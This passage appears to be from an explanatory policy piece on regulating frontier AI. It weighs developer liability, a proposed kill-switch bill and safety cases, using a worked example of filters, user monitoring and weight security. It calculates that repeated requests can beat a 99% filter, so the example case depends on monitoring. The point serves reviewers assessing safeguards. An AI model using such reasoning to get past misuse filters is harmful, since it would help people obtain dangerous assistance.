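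Making developers liable for the harm their models cause would not require reviewers. A company that expected to pay for a disaster would have a reason to test thoroughly, and courts would not need a testing standard set in advance. Liability works best for moderate harms that a court can trace to one model. After a catastrophe, the company may be unable to pay for the damage. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the developer has $10 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $100 million, so it would have far too little reason to hold back the release. Compulsory insurance would only narrow this gap, because no insurer would cover the full $1 trillion.

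The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government act after a model's release. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or slow a model that the department considered too dangerous, and companies would have to build the technical means to comply, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would not delay ordinary releases, and it could help with dangers that testing had missed. A shutdown order would not stop people from running weights they had already downloaded.

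### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British regulators require them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. For a hosted model, the main claim might be that releasing it will not significantly help a beginner make a dangerous virus. The supporting claims could be:

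- filters block 99% of requests for such help, as red-team tests show
- monitoring detects and bans persistent users within an hour, as a trial with fake accounts shows
- thieves cannot easily steal the weights, as an outside security review shows

A reviewer can look for the weakest step in the company's safety case. If the filters block 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. The case therefore depends heavily on monitoring, which a list of test scores would not have made clear, and the reviewer should ask how many requests a user can send before the company notices.

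Safety cases place the burden of proof on the company that knows the model best, and they suit general-purpose models because developers can adapt the argument to each one. But a long, orderly document can hide poor reasoning. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe.

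Reviewers still have to decide what "acceptably safe" means, although they can do so for one product and one use at a time. Congress could try safety cases without creating a separate system. The American AI Security Act would make developers give the NSA information about their training, tests and deployment plans, and Commerce could require them to present it as a safety case.
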